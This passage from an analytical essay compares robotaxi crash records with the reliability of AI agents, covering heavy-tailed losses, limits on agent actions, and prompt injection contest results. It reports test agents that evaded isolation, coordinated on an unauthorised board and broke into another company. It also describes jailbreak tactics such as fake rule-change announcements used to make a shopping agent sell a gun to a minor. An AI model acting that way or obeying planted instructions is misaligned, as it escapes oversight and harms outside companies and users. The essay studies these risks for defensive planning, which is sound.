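Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, collected police reports on crashes involving human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024, excluding freeways. The reports covered 900,509 cases of a driver being in a crash. Nobody was hurt in 58% of these cases, and somebody died in one of every 184. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts the national toll at 36,640 deaths in 2025, or 1.10 for every 100 million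 miles driven. At 13,000 miles a year, that is one death in about 7,000 years of driving. Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* reports that the rate fell to 1.02 in the first half of 2026.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo calculates that they had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Crashes that caused a serious injury or a death were 95% less common. These percentages imply about 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,024, and about 3 serious ones where they would have had 58. Luck may have kept the number of serious crashes down to 3, but even if the true average for that distance were nearly 9, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, the reduction in serious crashes would still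 be about 85%.

Teoh and colleagues assessed Waymo's crash record in a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Companies had to report even tiny scrapes to the federal government, while human drivers often report nothing, so the researchers read the account of each robotaxi crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about it. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. Waymo did worse than human drivers only in Austin, by 3%, based on two crashes. The assessment comes from outside the company but is not fully independent, because Waymo supplied both the mileage and the crash accounts.

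Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so comparing Waymo with it may mostly show how well automatic emergency braking works. Waymo answers with an insurance study, written with the reinsurer Swiss Re, that also compared its cars with recent human-driven models. Waymo's bodily injury claims were 90% below those for recent models and 92% below those for all cars, so the age of the cars explains little of the gap.

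Another objection is that 31 of the 64 Waymos in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted were empty, and an empty car has fewer people to injure, however it drives. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed were also 82% rarer. That is a good answer for injuries as a whole, but it doesn't show how much of the 82% comes from empty seats. According to Infobae, Koopman thinks dashboards of totals can work as publicity that plays down rare cases. When a Waymo passed a school bus in Austin after a remote assistant's wrong answer, it hit nobody, so the incident isn't counted in any of these crash rates.

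There is much less evidence on deaths. At the national rate, about three deaths would be expected in 271 million miles, and Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven far enough to compare deaths alone. Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* found one death in federal reports on Waymo's cars for the year to May 2026. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and fell into the road, and the driver of another car hit the rider and fled.

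Even so, the injury record is a reasonable guide to the deaths, because one crash can harm only a limited number of people. A car holds about five people, can hit only those in its path, and stops within seconds. Pile-ups and crashes with coaches can be much worse, but a toll of 36,640 deaths requires tens of thousands of separate crashes. Totals of this kind change slowly, so one year's toll predicts the next quite well. The 6.7% fall in deaths that NHTSA projects for 2025 would be the fifth largest in its records, and the death rate stayed between 1.08 and 1.38 per 100 million miles from 2014 to 2025.

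### Losses without a typical size

Software losses have no such physical limit. One command can delete one file or a whole database, and one email can expose one client or all of them. Such losses may be heavy-tailed, which means so unequal that a few events make up much of the total. A common model for them is the Pareto distribution. If the smallest loss is $1,000, the chance that a loss exceeds some larger amount x is:

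chance of a loss above x = (1,000 / x)ᵃ

The exponent a sets how quickly large losses become rare. When a is 2, a loss ten times as large is 100 times as rare, but when a is 1.05, it is only about 11 times as rare. When a is greater than 1, the average loss is 1,000 × a / (a − 1).

| Exponent | Median loss | Average loss | Chance of a loss above $1 million | Share of total from the largest 1% of losses |
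|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1,400 | $2,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10% |
| 1.2 | $1,800 | $6,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 46% |
| 1.05 | $1,900 | $21,000 | 1 in 1,400 | 80% |

The median loss hardly changes from row to row, but the average is ten times as large in the last row as in the first. A dozen ordinary errors would therefore look about equally mild under each exponent.

A tenfold rise in the average loss cancels out one nine of reliability. Suppose, as in the worked example in the first section, that a company's agents do a million tasks a year and 0.2% of them end in a lasting failure. Those 2,000 failures cost about $4 million a year on average if the exponent is 2, and $42 million if it is 1.05. To get back to $4 million, the company would have to cut its lasting failure rate to about 0.02%.

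The company would also struggle to find out which exponent it faces. Suppose it has recorded 100 lasting errors. At an exponent of 1.05, there is a 93% chance that none of them cost more than $1 million. The losses in such a record would average about $6,100, compared with a true average of $21,000. At an exponent of 1.2, a record with no loss above $1 million is even more likely, and its losses would average about $4,500, compared with a true average of $6,000. The two recorded averages are close enough that random variation could hide the difference. At 1.05, the company would need about 4,200 recorded errors for a 95% chance of seeing even one loss above $1 million. If it improved its agents in the meantime, many of those errors would come from software it no longer used.

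When the exponent is 1 or less, losses have no finite average. Losses ten times as large are at most ten times as rare, so each tenfold step in size adds at least as much to the average as the step before, and the sum grows without limit. Real losses have a ceiling, but the average then depends mostly on where that ceiling is. At an exponent of 0.8, the average is about $16,000 with a ceiling of $1 million and about $75,000 with a ceiling of $1 billion.

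These exponents are illustrations and were not measured on agents. Exponents measured on data breaches or other cyber losses would be only a rough substitute, because many of those losses come from attacks on systems that people run. Knight's loss, which was 460,000 times the smallest loss in the example, does suggest that an exponent of 2 is too optimistic for software in general. At an exponent of 2, only about one error in 210 billion would be that large, compared with about one in 880,000 at 1.05. But a brokerage can lose far more than most companies, so this one case is not enough to determine the exponent.

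### Who pays for the largest losses

A company cannot lose more than it is worth, so others bear the rest of a very large loss. At an exponent of 1.05, the average loss is $21,000, but a company worth $1 million bears only about $6,800 of it. The other two-thirds falls on customers, suppliers, insurers, and anyone whose data the agent exposed. A small company could therefore save money by running an agent unsupervised, even when the agent costs everyone together more than it saves.

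Car crashes also harm outsiders, which is one reason states license drivers and require insurance. But a crash usually leaves a few identifiable victims with large claims, while a data leak may leave millions of people with small claims. Most of those people will never find out which company lost their data.

Suppose a leak of Social Security numbers like the one Karpathy described to Patel costs 200 million people $10 each in time and worry, or $2 billion. If a death counts as $10 million, an assumed figure of the kind regulators use to weigh safety rules, the leak does as much harm as 200 deaths. No ordinary car crash does nearly that much harm, but American traffic killed about 100 people a day in 2025, so the leak would be as harmful as about two days of traffic deaths.

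Many people would reject this exchange of money for lives, because a fatal crash can't be undone, while most victims of a leak lose very little and can recover. Averaging also hides the few victims who lose all their savings to a thief. Cummings is right about the gravity of harm to a single person. She counted at least 25 confirmed deaths in the United States linked to automated driving and driver-assistance systems since 2016. Karpathy's "almost unbounded" describes how many people one software error can affect, so the two claims are compatible.

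Cummings compared cars with language models that produce text for a person to read. An agent can also act on its own errors, for example by paying an invoice or deleting a storage volume. How often those errors are fatal depends on the work people give it. An agent that drafts marketing emails is unlikely to kill anyone, but one that updates prescriptions or assigns ambulances could do so with a single wrong entry that would look as minor in a log as a misspelt name.

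### One fault in a fleet or in many companies

Every car in Waymo's fleet runs the same driving software, so a fault in one car is probably in all of them. That is why the school-bus recall covered thousands of cars. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* puts the fleet at more than 4,000 now. In May 2026, Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to fix how its cars handled construction sites. Tucson.com found no Phoenix incidents related to freeway construction in the federal data. Waymo could remove the risk from every car at once because it controls the whole fleet.

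A fault shared across a fleet also does its damage gradually, because each car has to drive to the difficult situation. Waymo (2026) reports more than 4 million miles a week, or an average of about 24,000 an hour. If a bad update made the cars 100 times as likely as human drivers to have an injury crash, the fleet would have about nine such crashes an hour, based on Waymo's benchmark for human drivers. That would be terrible, but the company could stop the fleet long before the toll reached the thousands.

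Connections between the cars can make a shared failure happen faster. Cummings describes a driver stuck among 20 Cruise cars that had all lost contact with their remote centre. The cars stopped, as their designers intended, and caused a massive traffic jam. As in the San Francisco power cut, the harm was mostly delay, though she warned that someone could die if stopped cars blocked an ambulance.

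A general-purpose model may run the agents of thousands of unrelated companies. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million through an agent's error. An insurer that covers all of them expects ten claims a year. If the errors are independent, it will receive more than 20 claims in fewer than one year in 500, so a reserve of $20 million is nearly always enough. If one fault in the model causes all the losses at once, the insurer will on average pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average cost is $10 million a year in both cases, but a $20 million reserve would cover only a fiftieth of the $1 billion loss.

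Real companies fall between these extremes because they give their agents different tools and checks. A model that misreads a date format would harm a company whose agents book flights but hardly affect one whose agents summarise meetings. The model's developer can also withdraw it from every customer, much as Waymo took its cars off the freeways. But someone first has to connect reports from separate companies, each of which sees only a few errors and may blame its own instructions. Waymo can spot a shared fault more easily because it receives all the reports about its cars.

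### Agents that broke into another company

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days after it ended. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, investigated separately and reported the same month that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

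These numbers are strong evidence that copies of an agent don't fail independently. If each agent had an independent one-in-a-million chance of attacking another company, 700 attackers among 1,200 agents would be practically impossible. The agents shared a model and a task, and once they could exchange messages, they could also spread a plan. Among 1,200 human contractors with the same task, some would probably have refused or reported the others.

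METR judged that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test scored them, rather than to steal the answers. Hochstein, who watched OpenAI's conference talk on the incident, does not regard their behaviour as a mistake in the usual sense. The agents pursued the goal they had, but they used previously unknown security flaws to get past OpenAI's own protections. He writes that anyone would call a colleague who worked this way unreasonable. People can usually predict what a colleague will refuse to do, but he expects this to become harder with agents as they grow more capable.

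Past losses, which are often used to estimate a worst case, are a less reliable guide when software agents replace people. A company that replaces clerks with agents may look up what its clerks' errors have cost over the past ten years. That record includes misdirected payments and lost files, but almost certainly no case of a clerk breaking into a supplier's network to finish a report sooner. The agents may make fewer of the recorded errors and still be capable of causing a loss unlike any in the record.

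The only harm established in the Hugging Face case is the break-in itself. Nobody was hurt, and Hochstein gives no estimate of a financial loss. A record of losses might therefore list the incident as a small one that cost some staff time for investigation and repair. But an intruder with the same access and a different aim might have caused far more damage, and a record of actual losses would not show this. Road safety engineers have a similar reason to examine near misses as well as collisions. For each incident, a company running agents could record both the actual loss and the largest loss the agent's access would have allowed. The second figure does not depend on luck, and the company can estimate it in advance from the accounts, files and networks the agent can reach.

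## Users and outsiders who try to make the system fail

The supplier that sent an old invoice again under a new number did so by accident, which rarely happens. A fraudster who found out that the agent pays such invoices a second time would send one every week. The agent would still handle honest invoices as well as before, so the company could not tell from the error rate on those invoices how much money it was losing.

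A failure rate measured on a system's usual inputs doesn't predict how often it will fail once someone chooses inputs to make it fail. People have done this to self-driving cars, but an agent that reads email and web pages is much easier to attack.

### Random failures and searched-for failures

Suppose 1 input in 10,000 makes an agent fail. A user who sends it 1,000 requests a year has about a 10% chance of seeing a failure that year. Someone trying to make it fail can send 10,000 random requests and have a 63% chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). At one request a second, that takes less than three hours.

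If the developer adds another nine of reliability, so that only 1 input in 100,000 causes a failure, ordinary users encounter a tenth as many failures. The attacker's search for a failing input takes about 28 hours instead of about 3, but the attacker can then use that input repeatedly.

Random guessing is also a slow way to search. Suppose an attack works only if four details of a message are right, and each guess at a detail has a 1-in-10 chance. Guessing all four at once succeeds one time in 10,000. If the agent's replies show when a detail is right, the attacker can settle one detail at a time, which takes about 10 tries each, or 40 in all. A fifth detail would add another nine to the agent's reliability against random inputs, but this attacker would need only about 10 more tries. Real replies seldom reveal this much, so most searches probably fall somewhere between these extremes.

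Koopman's calculation about rare surprises looks worse when someone can cause them deliberately. In his harder case, testing misses 99,000 kinds of surprise. An ordinary driver will almost never meet any particular one of them, but an attacker who can stage surprises needs only one to make the system fail.

An attacker also affects c and u, the other two terms of the lasting failure rate. The attacker would look only for errors that get past the checks and nobody can undo. The values a company measured on accidental errors are therefore too high for deliberate ones.

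### Attacks on cars

In 2023, people in San Francisco put traffic cones on the bonnets of robotaxis, and the cars did not move until somebody took the cones off. Karpathy wondered what the office equivalent of this trick would be. Researchers have altered road signs, for example with stickers, so that image-recognition software misreads them. A pedestrian who knows that a robotaxi will always stop can hold one up by standing in front of it.

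Cones are cheap, but somebody has to carry each one to a car, in view of its cameras. A person who cones a car every five minutes can stop 96 in an eight-hour night if nobody removes any cones. At that rate, stopping Waymo's fleet of more than 4,000 would take about 42 people. An altered sign can affect every passing car, but only at one junction, and a car can also rely on its map if the map already shows a stop sign there. Neither attack earns the attacker any money. An intruder in the company's computers could reach many cars at once, but that is an ordinary computer security problem.

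One program can send a message to 4,000 agents in a few minutes, from any country. The sender can try again with different wording the next day, and a success may bring money, private data or access to another system.

These differences help explain why crash records remain useful for cars. Waymo's 271 million driverless miles include whatever pranks and obstructions people tried, so its injury rate reflects the current level of hostility. The rate would no longer reflect the threat if someone found a profitable way to make the cars crash. A company that tests its agent on last year's invoices has no comparable record, because last year's senders were not trying to deceive an agent.

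### How prompt injection works

Prompt injection is text that an attacker plants in material an agent reads so that the agent will follow the attacker's instructions. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* gives the example of an agent that searches a user's inbox and finds an email telling it to forward the last ten messages to a stranger, which a vulnerable model might do.

This is possible because a language model receives the company's rules, the user's request and the contents of the email as one stream of text. Developers train models to prioritize the company and the user, and they can mark which parts come from outside, but the model still has to work out which sentences to obey and which only to read. Most ordinary software separates commands from content more strictly, so a program that displays an email does not normally treat its sentences as commands.

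An agent that browses the web is especially exposed to planted instructions. Anthropic points out that any page, embedded document, advertisement or script may carry them, and that the agent can act on them by clicking buttons, filling in forms or downloading files. Attackers have more ways to reach an agent that reads from more sources, and the agent's tools determine what a successful attack can do.

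### Paid attackers

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a public red-teaming contest, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. From 8 March to 6 April 2025, almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 models. The agents did 44 simulated jobs, such as managing medical records. More than 62,000 of about 1.8 million attempts succeeded, and contestants got every model to break its rules in every job. Attacks hidden in material the agent read succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed straight into the chat.

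The researchers then replayed some of the successful attacks against 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. One attack per job made the models break the rules in 20% to 60% of the jobs. With ten attacks per job, most models broke the rules in nearly all jobs. These figures overstate what a beginner would achieve, because every attack had already worked on some model.

In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a later contest in which attackers also had to hide what they had done. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails. A planted message makes the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary, and the user sees nothing wrong. Across all scenarios, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate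 ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

An attack success rate of 0.5% amounts to more than two nines of reliability only as an average over all attempts. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed a selection of successful attacks, those that had succeeded against Claude and GPT models worked again on the same model at least half the time. A model that resists 99.5% of attempts may therefore fail about half the time once someone has found text that works.

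For every model, successes rose roughly in line with attempts, so the contestants as a group did not get much faster at finding them. This counts against the picture of a learner who needs only 40 tries. For several models, though, successes came faster for a while, possibly because contestants were reusing an approach that had worked. Unlike most real attackers, the contestants could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, so the researchers treat their success rates as an upper limit for a single exchange. The rates are not estimates of how often criminals attack real agents.

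### Defences that failed once attackers adapted

Developers often test a defence against a fixed list of known attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, instead designed attacks against each of 12 published defences. Most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Some of the defences dealt with prompt injection and others with users who try to extract forbidden content.

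Two of the defences clarified the agent's instructions by marking the trusted text or by repeating the user's request after the outside material. As few as 1% of fixed attacks got past them, but an automated search that kept revising its attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist injections, the search raised the success rate from 2% to 96%. Separate filters that inspect text for signs of an attack did little better. Three of the four let through over 90% of attacks, and the other let through 71%.

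Human attackers still outdid the automated search. On a selected set of scenarios, the search succeeded in 69%, while a group drawn from a contest with more than 500 participants succeeded in all of them.

Nasr and colleagues tested whether a defence could be broken, and deliberately did not measure how hard that was. They assumed attackers had plenty of computing power, and when testing filters they gave the search for attacks the filter's confidence score, which a real attacker might not see. A defence that takes an attacker days to break may still be worth having, and the researchers accept that filters stop unsophisticated attacks. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites another study in which adaptive attacks got past all eight defences tested, and describes such testing of web agents as still limited.

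### The newest models

Developers now publish prompt injection results in system cards, the reports on testing that accompany new models. The results depend heavily on how many tries the attacker gets. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one try, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every try had the same independent 4.7% chance, at least one of a hundred tries would succeed 99% of the time. Some scenarios must therefore be much harder to break than others, and the risk from a persistent attacker can't be calculated from the single-try rate alone.

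How often attacks succeed also depends on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, attackers got through at least once 78.6% of the time without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them.

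According to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), a prompt injection attacker with 15 tries succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. The success rate for a single try fell from 0.5% to 0.2%. On the same test, an attacker with 15 tries succeeded 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives a very different figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed on only about 0.05% of direct attacks. OpenAI's own automated attacker made those attacks through the chat, and the model did worse when attacks arrived through tools and outside content. The 0.05% figure is therefore a poor guide to the risk for an agent that handles email, because email is outside content.

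Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* compares models using attacks from public contests, and its test items are kept private so that they do not end up in training data. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that within 15 attacks, testers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. This is better evidence than a developer's tests of its own model, but real attackers can make more than 15 attempts or invent new kinds of attack.

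Even at a success rate of 0.2%, someone who sends one email to agents at 10,000 companies would get through to about 20 of them. Another nine of reliability would cut the 20 to 2, because this attacker is not searching for an email that works better. But if the attacker first spends a week finding one that works half the time, that email could get through to up to 5,000. The true number would probably be lower, since companies give their agents different tools and instructions.

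### Customers who deceive the agent

The attacker may also be the agent's user. In one job in the 2025 contest, a shopping assistant had been told that its customer was 14. Contestants still got it to buy a gun, even when it ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the most resistant models in the contest. Their methods included falsely announcing that the rules had changed and imitating the model's reasoning in text. In another job, they had to make a sales agent charge at least $350 for a vial of insulin, which the law capped at $35, though a real customer would want a lower price. These were simulations with prizes, so they show that users can talk agents out of their rules, but not how many customers try.

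People deceive human staff too. A shop assistant may believe a false claim that a parcel never arrived, but will probably become suspicious when the same caller repeats it for the fifth time. With a software agent, a customer can open 50 chats, try a different story in each, and post the one that works on a forum. Unless the company compares conversations, each chat looks like an ordinary complaint.

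When an agent grants a fraudulent refund, the share of cases closed without a human goes up, because the customer is satisfied and nobody reopens the case. A company that samples closed cases may also miss the fraud if it asks customers only whether the agent solved their problem.

A model that resists instructions planted in the text it reads may still comply with a dishonest user. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model roughly matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test. But in tests of coding and computer use without the safeguards Anthropic adds in its products, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared. The card also says that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

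### Whether better models will solve it

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that none of the attacks in 129 browser scenarios succeeded against Opus 5 in Anthropic's own software. Google's models have also improved. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most vulnerable model in Dziemian and colleagues' contest, and 45% of the replayed attacks worked on it, compared with 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. The later Gemini 4 Argon did best in Gray Swan's comparison.

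Developers can also search for failures themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes the automated attacker behind the 0.05% figure. OpenAI trained it through self-play and uses it to find weaknesses before a model's release and make the model more robust. Improving the safeguards around a model also helps. When Anthropic tested its browser agent against an attacker that tries and combines many techniques, improved safeguards cut the attacker's success rate against Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%.

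Many successful attacks may exploit the same few weaknesses. Dziemian and colleagues found 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and on nine models. They reasonably interpret this as a sign of a fundamental weakness in how models follow instructions. But if one template causes failures across so many scenarios and models, one improvement in training might remove them all, as Patel hoped general models would do for rare cases.

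Greater capability alone does not seem to make models more resistant to attack. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between a model's score on hard science questions and its resistance, and with 13 models it could easily have been chance. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted attacks about as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Gains in resistance appear to come from training aimed at it, and developers differ widely in how much of this training they do, or how well they do it.

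Zero successes in 129 scenarios is encouraging, but it doesn't establish even 99% reliability. If the scenarios were a random sample, the result would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, and attackers don't choose scenarios at random. In December 2025, OpenAI said that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

### Planning for attacks that succeed

A company can start from the assumption that some attacks will get through, and then ask what a deceived agent could do. An attacker out for money also has to cover the cost of the search. On average, a random search costs:

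cost of finding a failure = cost of one try / chance that one try succeeds

If each try costs one cent and has a 1-in-10,000 chance of working, finding an attack that works costs about $100 on average. If the agent can approve refunds of up to $500, one refund can more than cover that. Adding another nine of reliability, which lowers the chance to 1 in 100,000, raises the cost to $1,000, so the attacker needs two $500 refunds to break even. Cutting the maximum refund to $50 instead would also make the attacker need two refunds to break even.

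Neither measure is enough alone, because the attacker can repeat a trick that works. With the $50 maximum, the attacker is in profit by the third refund. A limit on total refunds can cap the company's loss, which a success rate from a contest cannot do. If the agent can pay out no more than $1,000 a day before a person reviews the refunds, and the reviewer recognises the pattern, the company loses at most $1,000, however skilful the attacker is.

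The limit has to be set in the payment system, where nothing the agent reads can change it. An instruction to the model, like Replit's code freeze, is not enough, because the model may follow a planted instruction instead. Dziemian and colleagues likewise call for both training and designs that restrict what an agent can do and keep untrusted text from steering it.

A fixed limit can also delay refunds for honest customers. The day after a faulty product goes out, the agent may use up its $1,000 by mid-morning, and everyone else who is owed a refund has to wait for the reviewer.

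## Limiting what the system meets and what it may do

Companies that run self-driving cars rely more on limiting the conditions in which the car drives than on limiting its actions. A car that never drives on ice doesn't need to handle ice well. An agent that reads email has much less protection from what it receives, so its owner has to depend on limits to its actions. A cap on refunds, for example, applies whatever message the agent has just read.

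### How a car's domain is written and enforced

California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires each company applying to run a commercial service to state its cars' operational design domain and certify that the cars cannot drive themselves outside it. The company must list the conditions in which the cars don't work reliably and explain how a car detects weather so bad that it has to stop. It must tell local authorities which public roads the cars will use, on which days and at what times. It must also keep its maps up to date as the streets change.

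Some approved domains are very narrow. According to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders*, WeRide could test in San Jose and Santa Clara only in the daytime, at up to 50 miles an hour, and in weather no worse than light rain or similar conditions. Zoox's area in San Francisco was part of one district, bounded by four streets.

A car can stay within a geographic boundary by checking its position against a map and planning its route accordingly. Weather limits are harder to stay within because the weather can change during a trip, so the company has to describe what the car does when it is outside its domain. A driver may take over, remote staff may tell the car to stop, or the car may reach a minimal risk condition by itself. The domain can also shrink at short notice. When an emergency official closes an area to the cars, companies have only two minutes to redirect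 them.

A company needs new approval to add an area or road type, change its operating hours, or raise its top speed by more than 15 miles an hour. For most light vehicles, it must first drive 25,000 test miles throughout the new domain and update its safety case. Waymo's whole fleet covers that distance in about an hour. At the injury rate Waymo uses for human drivers, 25,000 miles would produce about 0.09 injury crashes, so a test without one provides almost no evidence about injury risk. The test miles are better suited to finding map errors and confusing junctions. If problems appear later, the state can reduce the area, the hours or the number of cars, or require a person in each car.

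Waymo's domain in California grew over several years. In October 2018 it received the state's first permit to test without a safety driver, according to Automotive Fleet's *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2018). The permit covered a mapped area and roads with speed limits up to 65 miles an hour. A later commercial permit covered parts of San Francisco and San Mateo counties, according to the California DMV. CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025) reports that by November 2025 Waymo could operate on the San Francisco Peninsula, in San Jose and in an area mainly within the city of Los Angeles. That month, the state added the rest of the Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California.

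Waymo still could not carry passengers throughout the larger area. In *Advice Letter 0004*, it asked a second regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, to approve an updated passenger safety plan. The commission approved the plan almost nine months after the first approval. Waymo said it would expand gradually, opening in San Diego first while it continued testing in Sacramento, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo wins approval for drastic expansion in Los Angeles, Bay Area regions* (2026).

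The limits on weather and roads have almost disappeared. The domain that Waymo (2026) describes includes all road types, speed limits, rain and fog, but not driverless operation in widespread snow or ice. A domain excludes conditions that a map, a clock or a sensor can check, but most of the long tail remains inside it. For example, San Francisco's traffic lights went out inside Waymo's approved area, and a worker holding a stop sign can stand on any approved street.

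### Why free text has no comparable edge

A company can control which messages reach an agent, for example by accepting only those from registered customers, in English and without attachments. These rules restrict the sender and format but not the content. A two-line email about a real order can still contain a legal threat, a report of an allergic reaction, a question about someone else's purchase, or instructions planted by an attacker.

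A self-driving car's satellite position can show that it is outside the area where its developers tested it, but software agents have no comparable signal for messages outside what their developers tested. Developers can put a second model in front of the agent to reject unusual requests, but that model has to classify the same text, and it is most likely to be wrong about messages unlike any its developers expected.

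A form sets a clearer boundary because customers must enter an order number and choose a reason from a list. But removing free text also removes much of the reason for using a language model, and customers whose problem isn't on the list will choose the nearest reason or explain it in the comments box. A form can't limit what an agent reads on websites, because other people write the pages. The agent's owner can restrict it to a few approved sites, but many sites also display text from strangers, such as product reviews.

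The limits of a car's domain are unclear too. Light rain can gradually become heavy, and a map can be wrong, as it was in the Cruise crash. But a car can often measure how well its sensors are working and stop if they get worse, whereas an agent usually has no similar way to detect that it has misread an email.

### Counting the possible actions

An agent that can choose among 20 tools at each of 30 steps has 20³⁰, or about 10³⁹, possible tool sequences. A car has only a steering wheel, an accelerator and a brake, so the agent looks far harder to test.

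The comparison depends on how often the car makes a choice. Suppose it can turn left, turn right or go straight while speeding up, slowing down or keeping its speed, which gives nine combinations. If it chooses ten times a second, it too has more than 10³⁹ possible sequences of choices after just over four seconds.

Neither count measures how hard the system is to test. Most of the agent's sequences are pointless, such as looking up the same order 30 times, and a trained model would rarely produce them. The count also leaves out the agent's inputs to each tool, and a single email tool can send any text. Most of the car's sequences are erratic swerves that its software would never choose, but the road scenes it may have to respond to are unlimited, as are the emails an agent may receive.

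A more useful difference is that a car's actions vary smoothly. Two slightly different turns of the wheel put the car in nearly the same place, so testing one tells engineers something about the other. But an agent that gets one digit of an account number wrong may pay a stranger, and testing it with the right number doesn't reveal that risk.

A company can remove actions from an agent much more easily than from a car. Every car needs to be able to brake, which means it can also brake at the wrong moment. An agent that answers questions about deliveries doesn't need to be able to make payments.

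### Five limits on a refund agent

Suppose an online shop has an agent that reads customers' complaints, looks up their orders, pays refunds and writes replies. At first it has 20 tools, which give it the same access as a clerk.

The shop could begin by cutting the agent's tools to four, which read an order, track a parcel, pay a refund and reply to the customer. Thirty steps still allow about 10¹⁸ sequences of tool calls, but none can delete the customer database unless the agent has another way to reach it. The shop must therefore also keep stray access tokens, like the one PocketOS's agent found, where the agent can't reach them.

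The shop can make the order records read-only, so that the agent cannot mark a parcel as returned after misreading a message. An agent that can read every order and also write replies might still send one customer's address to another, so the shop lets it open only the orders of the customer it is dealing with. A review of each tool alone might have missed this leak, because it requires both reading orders and sending replies.

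Next, the shop allows refunds only to the card that paid for the order, and replies only to the email address on the account. If a planted message contains an instruction to send money somewhere else, the payment fails even if the model attempts the transfer. A dishonest customer with a real order can still get an undeserved refund.

Spending caps limit how much an agent's mistakes can cost, but losses within the caps can still add up. Suppose the payment system pays no more than $50 per order and $1,000 a day. If the agent issues 40 refunds of $25 a day and 5% of them are mistakes, the shop loses $50 a day, or about $18,000 a year, without exceeding either cap. The shop would have to check a sample of refunds to discover the loss.

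Finally, the shop can fix the workflow in advance. An ordinary program finds the order, checks the delivery date and calculates the refund. The model only reads the complaint and assigns it to one of five categories: damaged, missing, wrong item, changed mind or something else. The agent then has five choices instead of 10¹⁸ sequences. Complaints in the "something else" category go to a clerk, much as a car that cannot continue moves to a minimal risk condition.

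Now a customer writes that a phone charger overheated and burned her daughter's hand, and asks for her $30 back. The model chooses "damaged", and the program refunds the right amount to the right card. The agent has stayed within every limit, but nobody at the shop learns that it is selling a dangerous charger, whereas a clerk would probably have told a manager.

The caps also don't stop the agent from wrongly rejecting refund requests. If it rejects 60 requests a day and 5% of those rejections are wrong, three customers a day don't get money they are owed.

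These limits prevent the largest losses but not most of the agent's errors. A car's speed limit has a similar effect because slower crashes do less harm. California requires 10,000 test miles, instead of 50,000, for vehicles that can't exceed 25 miles an hour.

Tight limits also leave more work for people. If 400 customers write each day and 30% of the cases go to a clerk, at six minutes each, the shop needs 12 hours of staff time a day. The shop may then want to raise the $50 cap.

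The driving rules suggest testing the agent on larger refunds before letting it issue them. The agent could propose refunds of $50 to $200 while a clerk makes the decisions. If 300 proposals in a row are right, the shop can be about 95% confident that the error rate for such refunds is below 1%, provided the cases are typical. Thousands of correct refunds below $50 would be weaker evidence about the larger ones, which are likely to attract more fraud.

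### How narrow working agents are

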